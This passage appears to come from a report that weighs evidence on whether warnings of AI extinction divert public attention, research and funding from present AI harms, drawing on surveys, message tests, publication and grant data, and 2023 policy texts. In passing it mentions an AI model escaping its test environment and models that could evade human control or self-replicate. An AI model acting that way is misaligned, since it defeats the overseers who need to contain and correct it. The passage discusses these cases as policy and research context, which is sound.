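Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They questioned 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice. They registered their 69 hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

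Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about harms that AI is causing now, which they call "immediate risks", and another read about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

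Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The February study measured "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. In May they therefore asked separately about each outcome's likelihood over the next ten years and its impact if it occurred. In June they used all three measures.

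### What the headlines changed

In June, participants rated immediate risks well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, but rated the two about equally for impact. They were more concerned about present harms because they considered them more probable, not worse. The equal impact ratings are odd, given that extinction would kill everyone. The ten-point scale may partly explain them, since a participant who has already given job losses an 8 can rate extinction only two points higher.

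The table shows how the existential-risk headlines affected average ratings. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The adjusted values account for the number of hypotheses, because dozens of tests will usually produce a few low P values by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
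|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate risks | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
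| Likelihood, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

The May result for impact is the exception and the critics' best evidence. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted P value was 0.001 above the usual threshold for significance. The drop did not recur in June. The difference may be due to chance or to the design of the experiments. In May each participant rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of outcome, whereas in June participants rated all of them. The May sample was also half British.

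Hoes and Gilardi plot 95% confidence intervals for the average ratings but do not report any for these effects. Rough intervals can be calculated from the unadjusted P values. For immediate risks in June, they run from about −0.1 to 0.4 points for capability, −0.2 to 0.3 for likelihood and −0.2 to 0.4 for impact, all on ten-point scales. The June data are therefore hard to reconcile with a fall of much more than 0.2 points.

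That is good evidence against a large effect, although the article's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was also careful in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. The coefficients they report do not show whether, conversely, reading about bias makes people care less about extinction.

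### Concern is free and budgets are not

Participants in these experiments could rate both discrimination and extinction a 9. The causal model in the Noema essay depends on limits that a rating scale doesn't impose, such as a legislator having time for only one bill. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to a forced choice, but their article doesn't report the results of the rankings.

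Critics who make the diversion charge are also usually talking about people in power. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that policymakers used "AI risks" to mean proven risks until figures such as Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, began talking about extinction in 2023. Whether American and British survey respondents still worry about bias has little bearing on that argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, likewise says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open how warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

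Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage. Longer exposure can change minds about catastrophe. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and the speaker, Nate Soares, wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky and was one of the two researchers. The survey did not ask about present harms.

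In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 people in the United States read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major societal harms, and found that their views shifted substantially. The researchers asked about loss of control and the replacement of workers, among other things, but not whether readers had become less worried about discrimination. Neither study therefore counts as a replication of Hoes and Gilardi with a longer treatment, and no independent team appears to have published one.

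A warning's content may matter as much as its length. Swoboda and colleagues thought talk of catastrophe could distract people from current harms where it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist, and explicitly plays those harms down. A headline can warn of extinction without playing down current harms. An executive who tells a committee that bias is a minor issue compared with human survival does play them down, and that could have a different effect.

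The public's existing views on AI may also have changed since 2024. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that Americans have grown more worried since 2021 about AI harming them, other people in the country and future people. This is consistent with the idea that different fears about AI rise together, but a five-year trend can't isolate the effect of warnings. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) suggests that catastrophe may now seem less remote than it did to the participants in 2024.

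### Which warnings make people act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would do most to get them to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a representative. Worry does not necessarily lead to such action. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This technique, maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. A message scores well if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

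Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while people more often rejected those about inequality and mental health. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. According to the paper's footnotes, they were among the people moved to act by warnings of mortal danger, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that such warnings fail with everyone else. But they did have a strategy to recommend, which was to campaign on everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also guard against catastrophe.

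Some theme has to come last in a forced comparison, so the ranking doesn't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. Each theme was also tested with only three messages. One message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the mental health score, which would otherwise have averaged zero. Badly written messages could likewise have lowered the extinction score.

A British trial had a similar result on extinction. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. In an earlier funding proposal on Manifund, *How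 to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab had promised to measure actions as well as opinions. Jobs did much worse than in the American test, which had no environmental theme, so the order of the leading topics probably depends on the country and on which other topics are tested.

Campaigners may be able to combine warnings about present harms and catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, the polling firm Engagious had liberal and conservative Americans register their reactions to messages in focus groups. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the narrative that worked with both groups began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to an AI model that had escaped its test environment, and only then turned to catastrophe. Because the evidence comes from focus groups, it is suggestive at most.

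### What this means for the label

None of these researchers varied the definition of "AI safety", so any lesson about the label is an inference. For the catastrophic-risk community, the message tests give a practical reason to prefer a broad definition. If "AI safety" means preventing extinction, campaigners who use the term are leading with their least popular theme. If it also covers jobs and children, they can ask for independent audits, testing before release and legal liability on behalf of people who are already worried, and the same rules might later catch a dangerous model. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". They also admit that the plan could get no further than age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about loss of control. A narrow definition has more popular appeal if its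 defenders talk about weapons, since it includes mass-casualty misuse, which did better than extinction in the tests.

The same results are only partly reassuring for the present-harm community. The public cares about some present harms without anyone having to call them safety problems, and warnings about extinction have not obviously changed that. But this community mostly studies topics other than jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues had no theme for racial bias or surveillance, and inequality, the nearest one, did poorly. A broad "AI safety" campaign designed around what mobilises people might therefore concentrate on teenagers' use of chatbots and do little for job applicants rejected by AI systems.

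### Testing the people who set agendas

*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by state AI committees in the United States, notes that little is known about what policymakers consider when they legislate on AI. There appears to be no experiment, published in 2026 or earlier, in which legislators, funders or editors received a warning about extinction and then had to choose between priorities.

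The nearest precedent is an experiment reported in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). In late 2021, the two political scientists emailed all of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators and randomly varied the message. Some legislators received a story, for example about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information or only basic facts about the organisation that sent the email. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the basic email, about as much as expert information did, and social and ethical messages worked as well as economic ones. None of the messages was about extinction, and clicking a link takes little effort, but the study shows that researchers can run a randomised experiment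 on elected officials.

To test the diversion charge directly, researchers could send each legislator one of several briefing memos and then ask them to divide a fixed total of ten committee hearings among documented AI harms, catastrophic AI risks, and unrelated matters such as roads and schools. Suppose legislators who read a neutral memo give four hearings to documented harms, one to catastrophe and five to unrelated matters, while those who read about extinction give three to catastrophe. The result would support the diversion charge if the two extra hearings came from documented harms, and count against it if they came from unrelated matters.

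Another version of the memo could say outright that present harms matter less, which would test the condition that Swoboda and colleagues describe. Two more could contain the same facts but define "AI safety" narrowly in one and broadly in the other, to separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the warning. Researchers could run the same test with foundation staff dividing a grant budget and editors choosing among story pitches. People may divide imaginary hearings more generously than real ones, so the researchers would also need to follow the legislators for a year or two and count the bills they sponsored.

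## What publication, funding and search records show about diversion

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best evidence about researchers and funders is the papers they publish and the grants they make. For the wider public, the nearest equivalent is what people search for online. Unlike the surveys, these records track what people did rather than what they said. But nobody randomly chose which conferences or foundations heard warnings about extinction, so the records can show that one field grew faster than another without showing why.

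### Two maps of the research literature

Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often the two communities collaborate, starting with 102,329 papers that 12 conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences were general ones on machine learning or language processing. The other three were FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

Roytburg and Miller first kept any paper that matched at least one of 216 keywords, 114 for safety (such as "reward hacking") and 102 for ethics (such as "racial bias"). In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, keyword matching had a false positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and drop papers that were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords and were counted as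 purely safety, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and were counted as purely ethics, and 609 matched both lists.

The near-equal totals are weak evidence of which field is bigger. FAccT and AIES alone accounted for 1,349 of the papers, compared with 112 from SaTML. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, where the catastrophic-risk community publishes much of its work.

The definitions used in the sorting also overlap. "Content moderation", "hate speech" and "deepfakes" were ethics keywords, but the instructions to Gemini included, as an example of AI safety, a method for making language models produce less harmful content. A paper on stopping a chatbot from writing hate speech could therefore pass the filter as safety and then be counted as ethics.

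To measure collaboration, Roytburg and Miller looked at the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety author and 68.2% for those involving an ethics author. But 2,328 of the authors (51%) were mixed, meaning their papers matched keywords from both lists.

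The three percentages are consistent with each other if the calculation ignores mixed authors. For each link between a safety author and an ethics author, 73.5% implies about 2.8 links within safety, and 68.2% implies about 2.1 within ethics. That makes 4.9 of 5.9 links within a camp, or 83.1%, without counting any links to mixed authors. The finding therefore covers only authors who work purely on one side, and half of the regular authors are on neither. Among those it covers, about five links in six stay on the same side, compared with roughly one in two under random pairing.

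The "mixed" label is admittedly broad. "Explainability" was a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics one, so a single paper on explaining a model's decisions could get its authors labeled mixed.

Other measures in the same study make the gap look smaller. Roytburg and Miller measured the share of author pairs linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships. For pairs with one safety and one ethics author, the share was 16.9%, below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random but above the 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. Ethics authors were therefore slightly more likely to be linked this way to safety authors than to one another.

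The growth of each field would be more direct evidence on the diversion charge. Roytburg and Miller chart it for 2020 to 2025, but they give no yearly counts and do not test whether the number of ethics papers grew more slowly when the number of safety papers grew faster. Their 2025 data also omit NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, so a dip that year would be hard to interpret.

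In a March 2026 comparison of 3,555 ethics and safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether papers in one field address the other. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. They then sorted the papers into four groups by whether they scored high (3 or 4) on each scale, leaving out 19 papers that had no full text online.

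| Group | Engages with the other field? | Combines the two fields? | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from the ethics side. One of them argued that a focus on future existential threats obscures the harm that present systems have already done, which is close to the diversion charge. Even if all 26 made that argument, they would be 1.5% of the ethics papers. The charge seems to appear mostly in essays, open letters and interviews, and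 hardly ever in the research said to be losing out.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage, but their scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. Someone who writes about making an image classifier work on noisy photographs has no particular reason to discuss racial injustice. The scores are also somewhat unreliable. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 on the first scale and 0.38 on the second (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

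They found that papers that engage with the other field or combine the two mention discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do, but less often contribute methods for measuring or reducing unfairness. The individual differences were not statistically significant, so this is only a hint that engagement between the fields produces more concern about bias than work on it.

### Why separation is not diversion

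A lack of shared authors between AI ethics and AI safety does not show that safety is diverting resources from ethics, because two fields can both grow without collaborating. Suppose that each publishes 100 papers in one year and that five years later ethics publishes 200 and safety 400, with no authors in common. Ethics has still doubled its output. Diversion would mean that ethics would have reached, say, 250 papers if safety had grown less, and a count of shared authors cannot show whether that is true.

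Diversion can also occur when the two fields are not separate. If a fairness researcher drops a study of hiring software to work on deceptive models with colleagues from the other field, the two fields become better connected, but the present-harm community loses a study.

Rivalry is not the only possible explanation for the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from the two fields and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants. Technical researchers tended to value such research less and to collaborate less across disciplines. The main obstacles respondents reported were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so their sample probably understates the divide. Still, their results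 suggest that much of it comes from training and habit. A researcher who learned to evaluate models with benchmarks may not know how to run an interview study.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding out of their analysis, although they think it may be one of the main causes of open confrontation. Testing the diversion charge requires looking directly at attention and money.

### Search traffic, followers and early grants

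In December 2023, an AI governance researcher published what seems to have been the first attempt to test the diversion claim against data. He said he was closer to the catastrophic-risk community than to the present-harm community. He asked whether that spring's surge of interest in extinction risk had set back the present-harm community in policy, internet searches, social media followers or grants. He thought the policy evidence was mixed, since that autumn's American executive order dealt with bias and fraud while the British summit concentrated on catastrophe.

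He analysed Google search data from January 2022 onwards with a simple causal model. When a new chatbot is in the news, people look up many AI topics, so searches about extinction and searches about bias can rise together even if neither affects the other. He therefore allowed general interest in AI to influence both in the model, and estimated any further effect of interest in extinction on interest in bias. He assumed that any remaining causes of the two were unrelated.

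He measured changes in standard deviations, which reflect how much searches for a topic normally vary. When interest in extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 (95% confidence interval −0.44 to −0.10), while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, rose by 0.3 (0.06 to 0.49). For ten of the 14 topics, people and organisations he tested, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, with an interval just below zero, a result he left out of his summary. But raw interest in both copyright and AI ethics was higher after extinction entered the news than before.

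He called this weak evidence and said that the causal model was certainly wrong, because other things probably influence both kinds of search. Searches for copyright are also a poor measure, since people look it up because of songs and films too. As a check, he estimated the effect on searches for well-known figures in the catastrophic-risk community, which should be positive. The estimate was positive for four of them but slightly negative for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

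Several critics of the extinction warnings, including Emily Bender, gained followers on Twitter faster during and after that spring. This is evidence against the diversion charge, but it is weaker than it looks, because people may have followed Bender for disputing the warnings without caring about present harms such as wrongful arrests. Searches for her name are ambiguous in the same way.

The grants are stronger evidence against diversion. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the open letters, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on current harms, but they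 did not say by when.

As the analyst conceded, a foundation can take many months to approve a grant, so some of this money may have been under consideration before the warnings. The League and DAIR are also unusually famous. A county legal-aid office that wanted to challenge a benefits algorithm might have had much more trouble raising money that year, and it would not have appeared in his table.

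He also looked for a precedent in environmentalism, where concern about climate change might have drawn attention from air pollution. Exposure to dirty air has fallen in richer countries over the past decade, but it might have fallen further without the competition, so the precedent was inconclusive. He ended by doubting that the question was worth asking, arguing that the dispute over distraction would disappear if the two sides could agree on how large each risk is. He may be right, but a foundation has to set next year's budget while they still disagree.

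### The money since 2023

Funding has since grown on both sides, but very unequally. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of the catastrophic-risk community, published its totals in the second half of 2026 in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It reported committing $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

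The nearest counterpart on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard. When it launched in October 2025, the MacArthur Foundation described it as a $500 million, five-year initiative to give people a stake in the future of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the partners would first coordinate their own grants and would pool money the following year, so the $500 million is not a single fund. MacArthur, for example, announced $10 million in "aligned grantmaking" of its own.

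Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants in May 2026. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $8 million for the first recipients and $10 million for a later open call. DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, all of which work on present harms, received $500,000 each. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was 320 times the size of each of these three grants, and larger than what Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year.

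Funding for the two sides is hugely unequal, but it seems to come from different donors. The critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research Fortune (2025) reported, traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk largely to a few people in the effective altruism movement. She named the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange. None of them is a partner in Humanity AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her work as evidence that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured.

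Moskovitz's interest in AI is therefore most likely to have drawn money from other effective altruist causes, such as malaria prevention, but even those show no visible loss. Coefficient Giving distributes much of the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In November 2026 it promised another $3.5 billion to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). That brings the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion, including $2 billion for expanded work on malaria. Global health might have received still more without Moskovitz's interest in AI, but nothing in these figures suggests that civil rights groups would have.

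More money is coming from people who have not yet chosen their causes. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of AI safety funding depended on AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*).

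This is new money, so it could easily widen the gap without reducing grants to DAIR or anyone else. It is also where the definition of "AI safety" could make the most difference. If a newly rich engineer asks an adviser for a list of good AI safety charities, the narrow definition would exclude a group that tests hiring software for racial bias. If some of these donors would have liked to support such a group but never hear of it, the label will have diverted their money. This is a guess about the future, and the records so far cannot confirm it.

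Money from AI companies may also disappear if their share prices fall. Austin Chen, who founded the grant platform Manifund, writes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that he suspects Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to the value of AI companies. A crash could therefore shrink safety funding for reasons unrelated to the other community, just as the boom has expanded it.

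### How the definition moves the totals

None of these funders publishes a figure for "catastrophic risk" or "present harms". Each uses a category of its own.

| Money | Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 (projected) | Over $1 billion | The same | Coefficient Giving |
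| Coefficient Giving, 2026 so far | Over $150 million | Biosecurity, counted separately | Coefficient Giving |
| Humanity AI, five years | $500 million | Arts, labour, democracy, education and security | MacArthur Foundation |
| Humanity AI, pooled grants announced in May 2026 | Over $18 million | First recipients and an open call | Mellon Foundation |
| A few effective altruist donors, several years | Over $1 billion | Studying or reducing existential risk | Fortune |

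Coefficient Giving's figures leave out biosecurity, although a man-made pandemic is one of the disasters that the catastrophic-risk community most fears from AI. Including biosecurity would raise the 2025 total from $351 million to $416 million. The grants that the organisation lists publicly under two of its funds add up to roughly $400 million for the same year. Transformer's figure for the same funder, more than $205 million since January 2024, is much lower, presumably because it covers fewer grants or a shorter period.

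The present-harms category is even looser. Humanity AI's first recipients included DAIR, but also Kinfolk Tech, which received $500,000 to "reimagine how people remember" through art and technology, and the Council on Foreign Relations, which will analyse AI issues facing the United States and the world. The coalition's $10 million open call, which Humanity AI (2026) announced in September, covers education, labour and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture. Discrimination, surveillance and deepfakes are not among the headings, although a suitable project could address any of them.

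Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* also requires projects to be "community-led", meaning that the people the technology affects most set the goals and drive the work. A teachers' union that wants a say over classroom chatbots would fit well. A university laboratory's project to measure error rates in face recognition would be much closer to what FAccT publishes, but it might not fit unless people who had suffered from the errors directed the work.

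Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety, as whatever reduces harm from AI, would not cover all of the $500 million either. It would include a project to stop employers from using AI to monitor workers abusively, but probably not one that helps artists use AI well, because that project aims to provide a benefit rather than reduce harm. Present-harm researchers who describe the $500 million as "our" budget are therefore overstating the amount, as are catastrophic-risk campaigners who cite it to show that the other side is well funded.

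The ratio between the two sides depends heavily on these choices. If Coefficient Giving's total for 2026 is $1 billion, the ratio is 10 to 1 against the $100 million that Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year, and about 55 to 1 against the $18 million in pooled grants. Adding biosecurity to the larger side raises the second ratio to 64 to 1. The Chronicle of Philanthropy mentions another coalition, including the Gates Foundation and the Ballmer Group, which promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, parole officers and social workers. Counting that as money for present harms would add about $67 million a year to the smaller side and lower the first ratio to 6 to 1.

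The lower figures are the hardest to defend, because building an AI tool for parole officers is not obviously work against the harms of AI, and some present-harm researchers might consider it one of the harms. But every ratio here leaves out university budgets, government research grants and the foundations' other giving, and each side of the comparison mixes promises with grants already made. Anyone calculating a full total would also have to decide whether to include a developer's own charity, such as the OpenAI Foundation. The imbalance exists under any of these definitions, but its size depends mostly on what the person counting chose to include.

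### What a test of diversion would need

Even an accurate ratio cannot test the diversion charge, because nobody can observe what present-harm work would have received if fewer people had warned of extinction. Researchers therefore need a proxy for that amount.

One way to test for diversion is to compare the same foundations' grants to two causes over time. Suppose a foundation gave $10 million in 2022 to groups fighting discrimination by AI and another $10 million to groups fighting housing discrimination. News about extinction should not affect the housing grants, so their growth shows roughly how much the foundation's civil rights giving would have grown anyway. If the housing grants reach $14 million by 2025 and the AI grants reach only $12 million, the AI groups received $2 million less than expected. If the foundation has meanwhile begun giving $2 million a year to research on loss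 of control, the diversion charge has some support. If it has given nothing to that research, the shortfall needs another explanation.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months before the open letters, complicates the comparison because it made all kinds of AI work more fashionable. That would increase grants for work on AI discrimination and could hide a diversion. A careful study would therefore also compare foundations that took up catastrophic risk with similar ones that did not, since ChatGPT affected both.

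Manifund's *Trace* is a public database of AI safety grants from many funders, but there seems to be no equivalent for present harms. A researcher would have to collect those grants from each foundation's website and tax filings, then decide which ones to count. Humanity AI makes this harder because it will distribute much of its money through ten partners, each of which describes its grants differently. Two researchers who classified grants differently could reach opposite conclusions from the same filings, so they would need to publish their classification rules before looking at the totals.

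The clearest evidence of diversion would be grant applications that a programme officer liked but turned down, with a note that the money had gone to something more urgent. Foundations rarely publish such records. A few large foundations could settle much of this argument by letting researchers read their rejection files.

Money may not be the scarcest resource either. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent. It gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Those recruits will come from mathematics departments, but others may come from research on present harms. A young computer scientist who studies unfair lending software, for example, has many of the skills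 that an alignment group needs, and may get an offer at twice the pay. If she accepts, the present-harm community loses a researcher without any funder cutting an ethics grant or changing its priorities.

Published papers could show whether this happens often. Each of the 2,328 mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's data has at least two dated papers, so a researcher could check whether more of them moved from ethics to safety after the spring of 2023 than in the years before, and whether as many moved the other way. Roytburg and Miller pooled all the years, so their results do not answer these questions. A one-way flow would be the first direct sign of diversion in the research record, although it would take interviews to find out whether the warnings or the salaries had persuaded these researchers.

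## How governments have drawn the line, and what followed

Governments leave a clearer record of their choices than foundations do, because officials usually have to put in writing what a summit, an institute or a law is for. These texts show which harms officials took on and which they left to others, but officials' motives are harder to establish. If a government drops work on bias because it fears extinction more, that would support the diversion charge, but it may instead have dropped the work because it objects to it.

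### Broad words and narrow duties in 2023

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction to the event, noted that AI safety had no agreed definition and proposed defining it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", including psychological and economic harm to individuals. The government focused the summit mainly on two risks from the most capable models: misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and loss of control. It wrote that it did not want to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought these "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies.

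The summit needed a limited agenda because it lasted two days and had about 100 attendees, but the agreement it produced made the same split. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union called fairness, bias mitigation and privacy "critically important", but agreed a programme of joint research and policy only for risks at the "frontier" of AI.

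Some critics objected to the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society. He complained that what counted as a "frontier model" kept changing, and that the term left existing models out of "governance, regulation, and attention". Others suspected AI companies of using the term to delay rules for products they were already selling.

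The summit did include a roundtable on present harms, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford. Her summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023), described the societal risks of frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy", an example of how people who wanted these harms on the agenda had begun to use the language of extinction risk.

The American vice president did the same in a speech at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks were profound threats. She then asked if it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a woman to have an abusive partner threaten her with explicit deepfakes. She argued that to define AI safety, governments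 had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

In the same speech, Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute and the ten foundations' $200 million for work on current harms. A summit about catastrophic risks therefore gave people working on present harms a public platform, whether or not it influenced the funding.

Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its eight principles included civil rights, workers' interests, consumer protection and privacy. Even its definition of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, covered "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

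The order's reporting duties for developers were much narrower. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, or evade human control. The duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote testing guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run for risks involving biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication, but not tests for discrimination.

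This does not mean that discrimination lost out, because Biden promised to enforce existing consumer protection laws against it, and a law with penalties can do more than a reporting requirement. This mix of measures helps explain why the researcher who tested the diversion claim that December found the policy evidence inconclusive.

Some advocates focused on present harms distrusted the broad definition of AI safety itself. Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of the Truman administration. Truman's officials presented the protection of Black Americans from white mobs as a "right to safety" from lawless violence. In Murakawa's account, this made police violence look legitimate so long as officers followed procedure, and reform came to mean modernising police bureaucracy. Chen feared that "safe AI" would likewise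 leave activists arguing over audits and reporting rules while companies went on collecting data and weakening workers. This is only an analogy, but it points to a drawback of the broad definition for the people it is supposed to include.

### The warning in 2024

By March 2024 the new American institute's remit ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. A committee that advises the White House on AI held a panel on what "AI safety" should cover. One person who attended told Semafor that the broad definition combined inherently political subjects, such as content moderation, with non-political ones, such as bioweapons. The danger was that conservatives would come to take "AI safety" to mean "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and campaigners worried that such episodes would discredit the whole field.

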